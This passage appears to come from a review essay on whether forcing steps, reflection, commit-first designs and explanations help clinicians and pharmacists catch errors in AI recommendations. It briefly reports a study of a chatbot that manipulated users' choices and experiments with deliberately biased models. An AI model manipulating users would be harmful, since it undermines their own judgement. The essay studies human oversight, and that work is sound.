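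The proposal fits a popular account of the mind as two systems. System 1 is fast and automatic, and lets an experienced doctor recognise a common illness almost at a glance. System 2 is slow and works through the evidence step by step. System 1 relies on shortcuts that usually work but sometimes mislead. One result is availability bias, in which a doctor favours a diagnosis because it comes to mind easily, perhaps after a similar case last week. On this account, a misdiagnosis happens when System 2 fails to correct a System 1 mistake, so doctors need a rule that makes them use System 2.

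Some safety measures work without anyone having to think about them. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, give the example of removing concentrated potassium from hospital wards so that nobody can give it by mistake. A cognitive forcing rule is much weaker because it works only if the doctor consciously applies it. They also acknowledge that many biases operate unconsciously, which makes it hard to know when to apply the rule. Forced provenance review avoids this problem by showing the step on screen every time, but reviewers may become habituated to it.

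### The objection that doctors lack knowledge

In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) reject this explanation of errors, arguing that slow thinking produces errors too and that the underlying cause is a lack of access to the right knowledge. A pharmacist who doesn't know the kidney function limit for metformin could study a patient's latest score for five minutes and still approve the renewal.

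Investigations of real errors are a poor guide to how often bias is to blame. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* cites research that seems to support Croskerry, in which faulty reasoning contributed to around 75% of the diagnostic errors investigated in US academic hospitals. But investigators usually know how the case ended, and this can affect their judgment. Zwaan and colleagues asked experts in diagnostic error to identify biases in written accounts of doctors at work. The experts' agreement on which biases were present was close to zero, and they found twice as many when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong, although the doctor had done exactly the same things.

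Norman's side also relies on several studies that found doctors reach correct diagnoses faster than incorrect ones. This is weak evidence that extra thought doesn't help, because hard cases take longer and produce more errors. The same pattern would appear even if extra thought improved every diagnosis.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because "lack of access" can include knowledge that a doctor has but doesn't recall. If this often causes errors, reminding doctors to be careful should do little, but a step that leads them to the relevant facts could help. Mamede, whose experiments are central to this debate, has written papers with both Croskerry and Norman.

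### Reminders to slow down and think

The simplest test is to tell people to take their time. In three experiments, one of them by Norman's group, researchers told some participants to be careful and thorough and others to go as fast as they could, and the two sets of participants were about equally accurate. But a general instruction can sometimes help. Mamede's group improved accuracy just by telling participants that faculty members had found the cases difficult. In another experiment, severe time pressure made novices less accurate.

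Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), tested Croskerry's approach more directly. They gave 145 final-year medical students a 90-minute seminar on two biases and how to counter them, while 46 others had that time for private study. More than three weeks later, all took a computer-based exam that included six test cases. Two cases had a second diagnosis that was easy to miss, such as a dislocated finger joint alongside a broken hand bone. Among the trained students, 52% looked for the second diagnosis, compared with 48% of the others. In two cases where the correct diagnosis was uncommon, 45% of each group found it.

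The last two cases had no second diagnosis, but 64% of trained students and 77% of untrained students reported one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups were therefore more likely to report a nonexistent second diagnosis than to look for a real one.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since it could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. It also wasn't randomised. The first eight groups of students to arrive got the training, and the next three didn't. In the cases with no second diagnosis, trained students got the main diagnosis right 76.5% of the time, compared with 55% for untrained students. If the seminar caused that difference, the paper's title is too harsh. But if the trained students were better to begin with, the seminar looks even less useful, because they still did no better at avoiding the biases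 it covered.

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial of something closer to an attestation screen. Medical students and doctors solved ten short cases online, each designed to trigger a particular bias. After every case, half of them had to complete a checklist based on the word "SLOW" before they could continue. They had to consider whether they were sure, what was missing from the data, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be.

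The checklist group averaged 2.8 correct answers out of ten, and the control group averaged 3.1. Most of the 300 recruits dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving 76 according to the paper's text, or 74 according to its tables. The researchers had wanted 168. Even with this small sample, the 95% confidence interval makes it unlikely that the checklist raised the average by more than half a correct answer out of ten, unless the dropouts distorted the comparison.

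The checklist group took only about 11 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants "simply rapidly clicked through the options", as the click-through hypothesis predicts. But when they interviewed 20 students and doctors who talked through the cases aloud, those who used the tool felt it made them more thoughtful and accurate. An organisation that asked its reviewers whether a new attestation screen was helping might also get answers that overstate the benefit.

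One randomised trial of training in biases had a better result. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals who learned about thinking errors and how to counter them made fewer mistakes in written cases about bipolar disorder in children. The training prepared them for a single diagnostic problem, so it may have taught them about the disorder as well as their own thinking.

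### Listing the evidence for and against

Structured reflection gives the doctor a more specific task. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes the procedure that Mamede and colleagues developed. The doctor reads the case and writes down a first diagnosis. She then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and any expected findings that are missing. She does the same for other possible diagnoses before making a final decision.

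Searching for missing evidence looks especially useful in a provenance review. For the metformin renewal, the pharmacist could easily list reasons to approve, because the patient already takes the drug and the AI's panel shows a kidney score of 58, with nothing that counts against approval. But if she asks what is missing, she will notice that the panel has no recent kidney test, and looking for one would lead her to the score of 24. She can take that step only if she knows that patients on metformin need an up-to-date test.

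The best-known test of the procedure is *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), an experiment by Mamede and colleagues with 36 residents in Rotterdam. The residents first evaluated the diagnoses in six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled the earlier ones but had different diagnoses. Finally, they worked through those four again using structured reflection. The table gives the average scores out of four.

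| Residents | Other cases, quick diagnosis | Look-alike cases, quick diagnosis | Look-alike cases, after reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-year (18) | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second-year (18) | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

After reflecting, second-year residents got about 51% of the look-alike cases right, up from 39%, and first-year residents got 58% right, up from 51%. These gains are useful, but both groups still got more than 40% of the cases wrong.

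It is less clear whether availability bias caused the original errors. Second-year residents did worse on look-alike cases, as the theory predicts, but first-year residents did better on them by almost the same amount. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia article about a disease and, six hours later, scored 56% on cases that resembled it and 70% on comparable cases that didn't, but a later experiment using Mamede's method with 117 residents found no significant bias. Reflection might still be worthwhile even if the errors had another cause.

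A more serious problem is that every resident reflected on cases they had already seen, so a second look might have helped even without structure. An experiment by Monteiro and colleagues suggests it wouldn't have helped much. They had residents diagnose cases as quickly as possible, then let them review any they wanted. About half of the first diagnoses were wrong, and residents changed only 8% of those. This suggests that people tend to stick with their first answer unless something makes them confront the evidence against it. But the review was optional, so the experiment isn't a fair test of a compulsory second look.

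Other experiments found no benefit from reflection. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) compared first impressions with a short and a long version of the procedure among 186 students. Neither version made them more accurate. Ilgen and colleagues gave students, residents and senior doctors cases from the same collection that Mamede's group used. They asked some participants to trust their sense of familiarity and others to do a directed search of the evidence, and found no overall difference in accuracy. A possible reason is that the instructions didn't require participants to look for findings that supported another diagnosis, though this explanation came after the result.

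### What the doctor already knows

If Norman is right, reflection should help most when a doctor has the necessary knowledge but hasn't used it. Some results fit this well. In one experiment, reflection helped residents only with complex cases and medical students only with simple ones. The residents could presumably solve the simple cases without it. In another experiment, reflection made residents, but not students, more accurate on cases with a prominent detail that pointed to the wrong diagnosis.

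These results suggest that the same forced step could help one reviewer but not another. An experienced pharmacist who has to name the evidence against a renewal may remember the kidney limit. A new employee who doesn't know the limit would spend the same time filling in the box and still approve the error. A specific comparison item that states the limit would help her more.

### Diagnostic checklists

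Checklists can supply some of the missing knowledge. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, divides diagnostic checklists into two kinds. Content-specific checklists list diseases to consider or features to examine, while process-focused ones prompt doctors to think again, with questions such as "what else can it be?"

AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists* describes an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues (2013) that compared two kinds of checklist with intuitive diagnosis among medical students. A list of possible diagnoses significantly improved accuracy, particularly in difficult cases. A general checklist against bias, with questions such as whether the student had considered the flaws of heuristic thinking, had no significant effect. The list of diagnoses may have contained the answer, so it worked partly as a hint. That is no drawback for an organisation that wants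 fewer errors, but it means the experiment isn't clean evidence that reflection helps.

Results for electrocardiograms (ECGs) are more mixed. AHRQ reports that a checklist of features to examine reduced reading errors in several studies by Sibbald and colleagues. But a randomised experiment in Rotterdam found no statistically significant improvement when 42 first-year residents in general practice read nine ECGs without a checklist and again a week later with one. Their average accuracy was 55% at first, then 63% with a content-specific checklist and 61% with a general one. The difference between the checklists was not statistically significant either, and some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same ECGs twice.

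Three of the nine ECGs were normal, and residents were no worse at recognising these when they used a checklist. This is weak evidence that checklists don't increase false rejections. Many diagnostic experiments can't test for this because they include only patients who have something wrong with them.

### Do specific prompts work better overall?

The most recent large meta-analysis, *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), covers 29 controlled experiments with 2,732 students and professionals. Results varied widely, partly because three studies let participants train with the tool first. Without those three, the tools improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). An average doctor using such a tool would do better than about 58% of doctors without one. Given the spread of scores in Mamede's experiment,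 that would be roughly four more correct diagnoses per hundred difficult cases.

Structured reflection appears to do better than this average. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, an earlier review of 44 studies, found an effect of 0.38 for guided reflection (interval 0.23 to 0.52). Its search ended in 2016, so it doesn't include the negative result from Lambe and colleagues. Many of the positive studies also came from the group that invented the procedure.

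It is plausible but unproven that prompts tied to the evidence work better than general reminders. Most of the individual trials point that way, and Norman's account offers a good explanation. The 2022 meta-analysis tested for factors associated with larger gains and found none, but with so few studies of each type, it could easily have missed a real difference. The evidence that either kind of prompt produces large gains is much weaker.

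### From ten cases to four hundred

Participants in these experiments had much less to do than the pharmacist does in a shift. Residents in Mamede's experiment reflected on four cases each. Participants in the trial by O'Sullivan and Schofield had ten cases and spent more than two minutes on each, about twice the pharmacist's 72 seconds. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that studies of how doctors think have mainly been experiments or simulations, and calls for tests in real settings. These experiments don't show whether someone who carefully lists the evidence against her fourth decision would still do so for her three-hundredth.

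The cases were also much harder than ordinary renewals. When doctors get half their first diagnoses wrong, changing an answer has a good chance of improving it, but in the pharmacist's queue, 99% of the recommendations are right. Suppose she would otherwise approve everything, and reflection led her to stop one in ten of the wrong renewals and one in a hundred of the correct ones. She would hold up about ten correct renewals for every error she caught.

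This makes it important to reflect on the right items. In an editorial on the 2010 experiment, the doctors Stephen Pauker and John Wong argue that reflection "must be applied selectively to be practical" (quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors*, 2010). It is hard to know when to apply it. Doctors have some sense of when they may be wrong, since the residents in Monteiro's experiment were slower on the cases they got wrong and more likely to choose them for review. But the metformin renewal looks just like the ninety before it, so the pharmacist probably wouldn't choose to reflect on it.

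## Does judging the case before seeing the AI's answer prevent overreliance?

A commit-first step makes the pharmacist record her own decision on every renewal before she sees the AI's answer, whether or not she has doubts. Its benefit depends on how she responds when the AI disagrees with her, and people in experiments have responded very differently.

### How strongly does wrong advice pull doctors?

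*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggestions were right for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Moderately experienced readers rated 81.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong. Their accuracy with wrong suggestions was much closer to that of the beginners than to that of the most experienced group.

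Some of that gap may come from the images, because the radiologists saw the right and wrong suggestions with different mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that an AI that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is far less accurate than those in clinical use, and that the readings had no real consequences. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens.

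An AI can also mislead by failing to flag something. The same review describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors, but the result matters for any plan to have people look only where the AI raises a concern.

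Language models pose the same problem with written cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

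That average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations were sound. If the sound ones helped both groups equally, the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, at about 28 points each. But the comparison group had good advice, so some of the loss comes from missing that help, and the trial doesn't show that doctors did worse than they would have done alone. It also had no untrained group, so it doesn't show that the training was useless.

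People may be bad at resisting confident advice from any source. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses about as much when the researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI. Primed double checks have a similar problem, and the obvious remedy for both is to get the second opinion before revealing the first.

### Buçinca's three forcing steps

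Buçinca and colleagues tested judging first alongside two other remedies. They showed crowdworkers photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained each with an estimate of the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the questions, the AI missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

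With the plain designs, participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with the AI's confidence. The forcing designs gave the same explanation, but made people do something first:

- **On demand:** the participant had to click a button to see the AI's answer.
- **Update:** the participant answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.
- **Wait:** a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.

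Each participant tried two designs, with 12 scored questions in each. The table combines the two plain designs and the three forcing designs.

| Share of answers | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient it wrongly suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
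| All questions: got the whole swap right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance when people chose what to remove. For the whole swap, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports making people pause or act in some way, but it doesn't show that deciding first works better than the other designs. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people with no AI still did best, and forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by using the AI.

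Forcing also barely changed overall accuracy. If accuracy rose from 8% to 27% on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, it must have fallen from about 72% to 67% on the questions where the AI was right. These are estimates from rounded averages, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing reduced reliance on correct advice.

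Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI errs. Suppose a forcing step adds *g* to accuracy when the AI is wrong and subtracts *l* when it is right. It then raises overall accuracy only if the AI's error rate is above

*l* / (*g* + *l*)

Forcing gains 19 points when the AI is wrong and loses 5 when it is right, so it breaks even when the AI is wrong about 21% of the time, close to the 25% in the experiment. The pharmacist's AI is wrong 1% of the time, so at the same rates forcing would prevent less than one error a shift and spoil about 20 correct decisions. Figures from meal photographs shouldn't be expected to carry over to prescriptions, and a missed error can be much worse than a needless delay. But for a very accurate AI, a forcing step is worthwhile only if it does almost no harm when the AI is right.

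Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. However, a commentator quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals to accept more friction in high-stakes work than consumers would.

Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing mostly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. On the questions the AI got wrong, these people went from 2% to 11% correct on the whole swap, while the others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved about equally at choosing what to remove, from 8% to 29% for people with a high need for cognition and from 9% to 26% for the others. Need for cognition may therefore matter only when the task is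 hard.

### Committing to a view and then giving it up

Schlicker and colleagues ran a much harsher test, published in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. In it, 48 participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Nobody warned the participants, and the instructions listed the AI's accuracy in validation as 96%.

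Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard each recording. The other half classified each recording and rated their confidence before seeing the verdict, then classified it again. Classifying the recording first made no difference overall. Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last.

In the last block, the group that answered before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Because the AI was wrong every time and there were only two possible answers, these scores are also the share of AI errors that each group caught. With 24 people in each group, the 13-point gap is imprecise. The published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of answering first to about 27 points against it. The trial is therefore better evidence that answering first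 didn't help than that it did harm.

Participants' first judgements did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse, but their final answers did. Many participants must have reached the right answer, seen the AI disagree and switched. Participants also became less confident in their first judgements from block to block. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and even when the researchers asked directly about changes, only 18 said they had noticed any.

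In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning, so they can't be certain whether the mismatch or the wrong advice caused the poor scores. The wrong advice seems more likely, because the mismatched pictures were already on screen when people made their first judgements, and those stayed about as accurate as before. A real AI's accuracy would also seldom fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases.

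Giving way may even have been sensible, given what the participants had been led to believe. Suppose that a doctor is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree about a yes-or-no question, the probability that the AI is right is

*a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *a*)]

When a doctor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI that she believes is right 96% of the time, she should put the chance that the AI is right at 86%. She should switch to its answer unless she has a particular reason to trust her own. The pharmacist is in a similar position, because most of the renewals she stops are correct. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer doesn't show a reviewer which of the two is better.

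### Radiologists who kept their first answers

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found that experienced radiologists rarely revised their own answers after seeing the AI's. Nineteen veterinary radiologists, with a median of nine years' experience, examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers first and could then revise them, but they changed only 70 of 10,560. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their original answer about 95% of the time.

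When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its verdicts from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged the X-rays first. This is weak evidence of a difference, since the researchers used a looser significance threshold than usual. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists checked carefully for those findings whatever the AI showed.

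Committing first reduced agreement with good advice as well as bad. On the findings that radiologists are least likely to dispute, those who committed first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% versus 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% versus 96%). By the break-even formula, committing first would improve accuracy on these findings only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, though differences this small could easily be due to chance. Overall, the two groups were 90% and 91% accurate, and the AI alone was 94% accurate.

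Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer did not appear to slow radiologists down. Those who committed first took a median of 139 seconds per X-ray, and the others took 152. But those who committed first found the AI less useful, and they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which is when that opinion would be most valuable.

### When the advice is mostly good

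*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 US doctors who worked through written cases either before or after seeing an analysis by a customised version of GPT-4. Those who judged the cases first scored 75% using their usual resources, and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The three-point difference between the final scores could be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

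The researchers didn't plant any wrong advice, and the AI alone averaged 87%. The trial therefore tests how well doctors use good advice, and provides little evidence on whether committing first protects them from bad advice. Like the two earlier experiments, it does suggest that committing first has a drawback when the AI is usually right.

Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's answer can influence the AI's. Doctors who committed first pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI was then supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. The doctor's answer apparently primed the AI's second opinion, which made it like most of the nurses' double checks. A commit-first system should keep the reviewer's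 answer from the AI until the AI has produced its own.

### Other forcing steps

Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs on 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases that came with biased AI recommendations. None reduced the influence of the bias, according to a summary by Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*. They were especially ineffective for people with a low need for cognition, which fits part of what Buçinca and colleagues found.

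Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested 150 people using a chatbot that steered them towards particular choices. People followed 71.7% of its recommendations when they saw no warning, and 53.7% when a warning appeared at the moment of manipulation. When they also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the others. Requiring a written response isn't enough by itself, although written justifications did help the students in Tao's experiment. Those students had to defend a specific decision, which may have been harder to do without thinking about it.

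The content of the question also seems to matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before deciding whether to accept its draft. Some had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, some had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task feel more demanding. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. Participants still thought the question about changing a step was more helpful.

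For the metformin renewal, asking "What does this recommendation assume about the patient's kidneys?" would serve much the same purpose as asking what evidence is missing.

### What might separate the successes from the failures?

Skill may explain part of the difference, because a first judgement is worth keeping only if it is good, but it can't explain all of it. Buçinca's participants were not experts, and forcing still helped them with the AI's errors. The heart-sound participants abandoned first judgements that were better than their final answers, and adjusting for experience and self-rated skill didn't change that result. Confidence may matter more than skill. The veterinary radiologists were doing their everyday job, while the heart-sound participants rated their own ability at 3 out of 5 on average.

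The accuracy people expect from the AI probably matters too. A figure of 96% gives anyone who disagrees a good reason to back down. The radiologists had less reason to, since about half of the findings their AI flagged were absent according to the reference diagnoses. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that stressing that the AI could be wrong made people less likely to pick up its bias. None of the commit-first trials varied the stated accuracy, so its effect on them is a guess. Organisations can't simply hide the figure, because a reviewer who knows that an AI is 99% accurate is right to take that into account.

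All of these commit-first designs let participants revise their answers, but some made it easier than others. The heart-sound participants had to classify every recording a second time, so switching took no more effort than keeping their first answer. The radiologists' first answers stood unless they went back and changed them. This could explain some of the difference between the two studies, although the tasks and the participants' experience also differed. A pharmacy could make switching harder by requiring the pharmacist to name the evidence that changed her mind. She would then be more likely to keep her objections, whether correct or mistaken, unless looking for the evidence showed her which ones were mistaken.

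The most important difference may therefore be whether people can check the answer. Buçinca's participants could look at the photograph again and see the ingredient that the AI had missed. Someone who replays an ambiguous heart sound hears the same ambiguous sound. The metformin case is more like the photograph, because the laboratory record would settle the disagreement. A commit-first step might work well there if the pharmacist were prompted to check that record after disagreeing with the AI, but none of these trials tested that combination.

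### What committing first can't catch

Even at its best, a commit-first step catches few errors that the reviewer wouldn't have caught alone. If *u* is the share of wrong recommendations she objects to at first, and *k* is the share of those objections she keeps after seeing the AI's answer, her catch rate is about *uk*. A pharmacist who would spot 75% of the errors by herself and keeps her objections as often as the radiologists did catches 71%. If she keeps only two-thirds of them, she catches 50%. If the outdated kidney score misleads her as well as the AI, they will agree and the step won't expose the error.

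She could also enter "renew" without looking. The AI has recommended renewal in all 400 cases, so she would never see a disagreement, and the log would contain 400 seemingly independent judgements that matched the AI's. People had little reason to do this in the experiments, where the AI was often wrong and nobody judged more than 40 cases. The pharmacist timing trial was longer, but its paper reports trust rather than accuracy, so it can't show whether people did this. In a real queue, the pharmacy would need to plant errors to distinguish these entries from real judgements, though entries made within a second or two would strongly suggest that she hadn't looked.

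## Do explanations and sources help reviewers find the AI's errors?

In many experiments, explanations have made people accept more of the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. The AI's stated reasoning and sources could still help a pharmacist find out who is right when they disagree with the AI, or give them a reason to doubt an answer they would accept too readily.

### Explanations that made people agree

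By 2020, several studies seemed to show that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was far more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow the AI would raise their scores. In one study, people sorting genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

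Bansal's team therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from law school admission tests. Some workers saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw reasons for the answer, which were highlighted phrases in the reviews or, for the logic questions, short arguments the researchers had written.

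On the beer reviews, workers scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and workers who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. Workers who also saw an explanation scored 88%, and no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made workers more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show.

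For the book reviews, however, explanations seemed to improve workers' accuracy when the AI was wrong by about 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that workers could spot most of the AI's mistakes themselves and so learned to rely on it less. The workers could learn this because they found out after every review whether they had been right.

The researchers also tested a display that highlighted evidence for both the AI's answer and the opposite answer when the AI was unsure. Workers followed the AI less often on those cases, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve.

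### Heatmaps from a biased model

A later medical trial tested whether explanations could help clinicians spot a faulty AI. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. Clinicians saw two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, coloured overlays showing which parts of the chest X-ray had most influenced the model.

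One biased model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. A clinician who recognized that the model was relying on age would have had good reason to ignore its prediction.

Clinicians were 73.0% accurate on their own. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. Heatmaps recovered about a fifth of the loss, but this could be chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the heatmaps' effect runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A moderate benefit is still possible, but the evidence is too weak to justify relying on these heatmaps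 as a safeguard.

Part of the problem may be that a heatmap shows which part of an image a model used, but not what the model used it for. A clinician who sees colour over the collarbone has to work out that the model is probably estimating age, and could easily mistake the colour for an imprecise overlay. Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

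Heatmaps from a useful model don't seem to add much either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

### When is an explanation worth checking?

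*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* argues that these disappointing results come from how much effort people choose to make. Someone who receives an AI's answer can accept it, solve the problem alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. Accepting takes almost no effort but leads to a mistake whenever the AI is wrong. The other two take effort, and people will choose them only if the likely benefit seems worth it.

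On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier. It adds little when the task is easy, because people can check the answer without it. It also adds little when following it takes as much work as solving the problem. The paper argues that most earlier experiments had this second problem. In a reading test, for example, following the AI's written argument took about as much effort as reading the passage.

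A simplified version of the account fits in one line. Suppose that a reviewer expects the AI to be wrong with probability *e*, that a check would reveal an error with probability *d*, that she gains *V* from correcting one, and that the check costs her *C* in time and effort. Checking is worthwhile for her if

*e* × *d* × *V* > *C*

A good explanation lowers *C* or raises *d*, while a bonus or a serious risk to the patient raises *V*.

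The researchers tested the account with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In a 50-by-50 maze, someone who sees only the suggested exit has to search 2,500 squares for a route. When the AI was wrong, its path always crossed a wall, so if the path is drawn in, she can check it by following the line and looking for a crossing. If the screen gives the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"), she has to match every word to a square, which takes about as much effort as solving the maze herself.

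The five studies involved 731 participants in total. Some of the comparisons reused people from an earlier study.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Participants compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Size of the maze, and whether it showed the AI's path | 340 | The drawn path reduced acceptance of wrong exits in the largest mazes, but not detectably in small or medium ones |
| 2 | Path drawn or written out | 340 | People accepted fewer wrong exits with the drawn path; the written path was no better than no explanation |
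| 3 | How obvious the AI's mistake was | 286 | Nobody accepted a wrong exit when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 4 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | 114 | People accepted fewer wrong exits with the larger bonus |
| 5 | How much money people would give up for an explanation | 76 | Explanations were worth more to people when the maze was harder or the explanation easier to read |

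Most of the account's predictions held, but not the researchers' expectation that the drawn path would also help in medium mazes. In the largest mazes, the path's benefit didn't detectably depend on need for cognition, which had seemed to matter for some of the forcing steps Buçinca and colleagues tested.

The effect of the bonus shows how weak the pharmacist's incentive to check might be. If the AI is wrong in a fifth of mazes and a check always finds the right exit, checking earns 10 cents per maze on average at the higher bonus and 0.2 cents at the lower one. The pharmacist's AI is wrong only 1% of the time, so for a check to be as worthwhile to her as to someone whose AI is wrong 20% of the time, catching an error must matter 20 times as much or the check must take a twentieth of the effort.

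The perfect result with the blue path is less useful than it looks. Only 15 people saw the path, and the software had to detect that it crossed a wall before changing its colour. Software that can detect this could reject the answer itself. Likewise, if a pharmacy's system can detect that a kidney test is fourteen months old, holding the renewal automatically would be safer than turning the date red and relying on the pharmacist to notice.

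Explanations were also unusually likely to help with the mazes, because every wrong answer came with a visible fault, and people need no special knowledge to recognise a wall. Jabbour's heatmaps also contained a fault, but reviewers needed some knowledge of how the model worked to recognise it.

### Partial explanations

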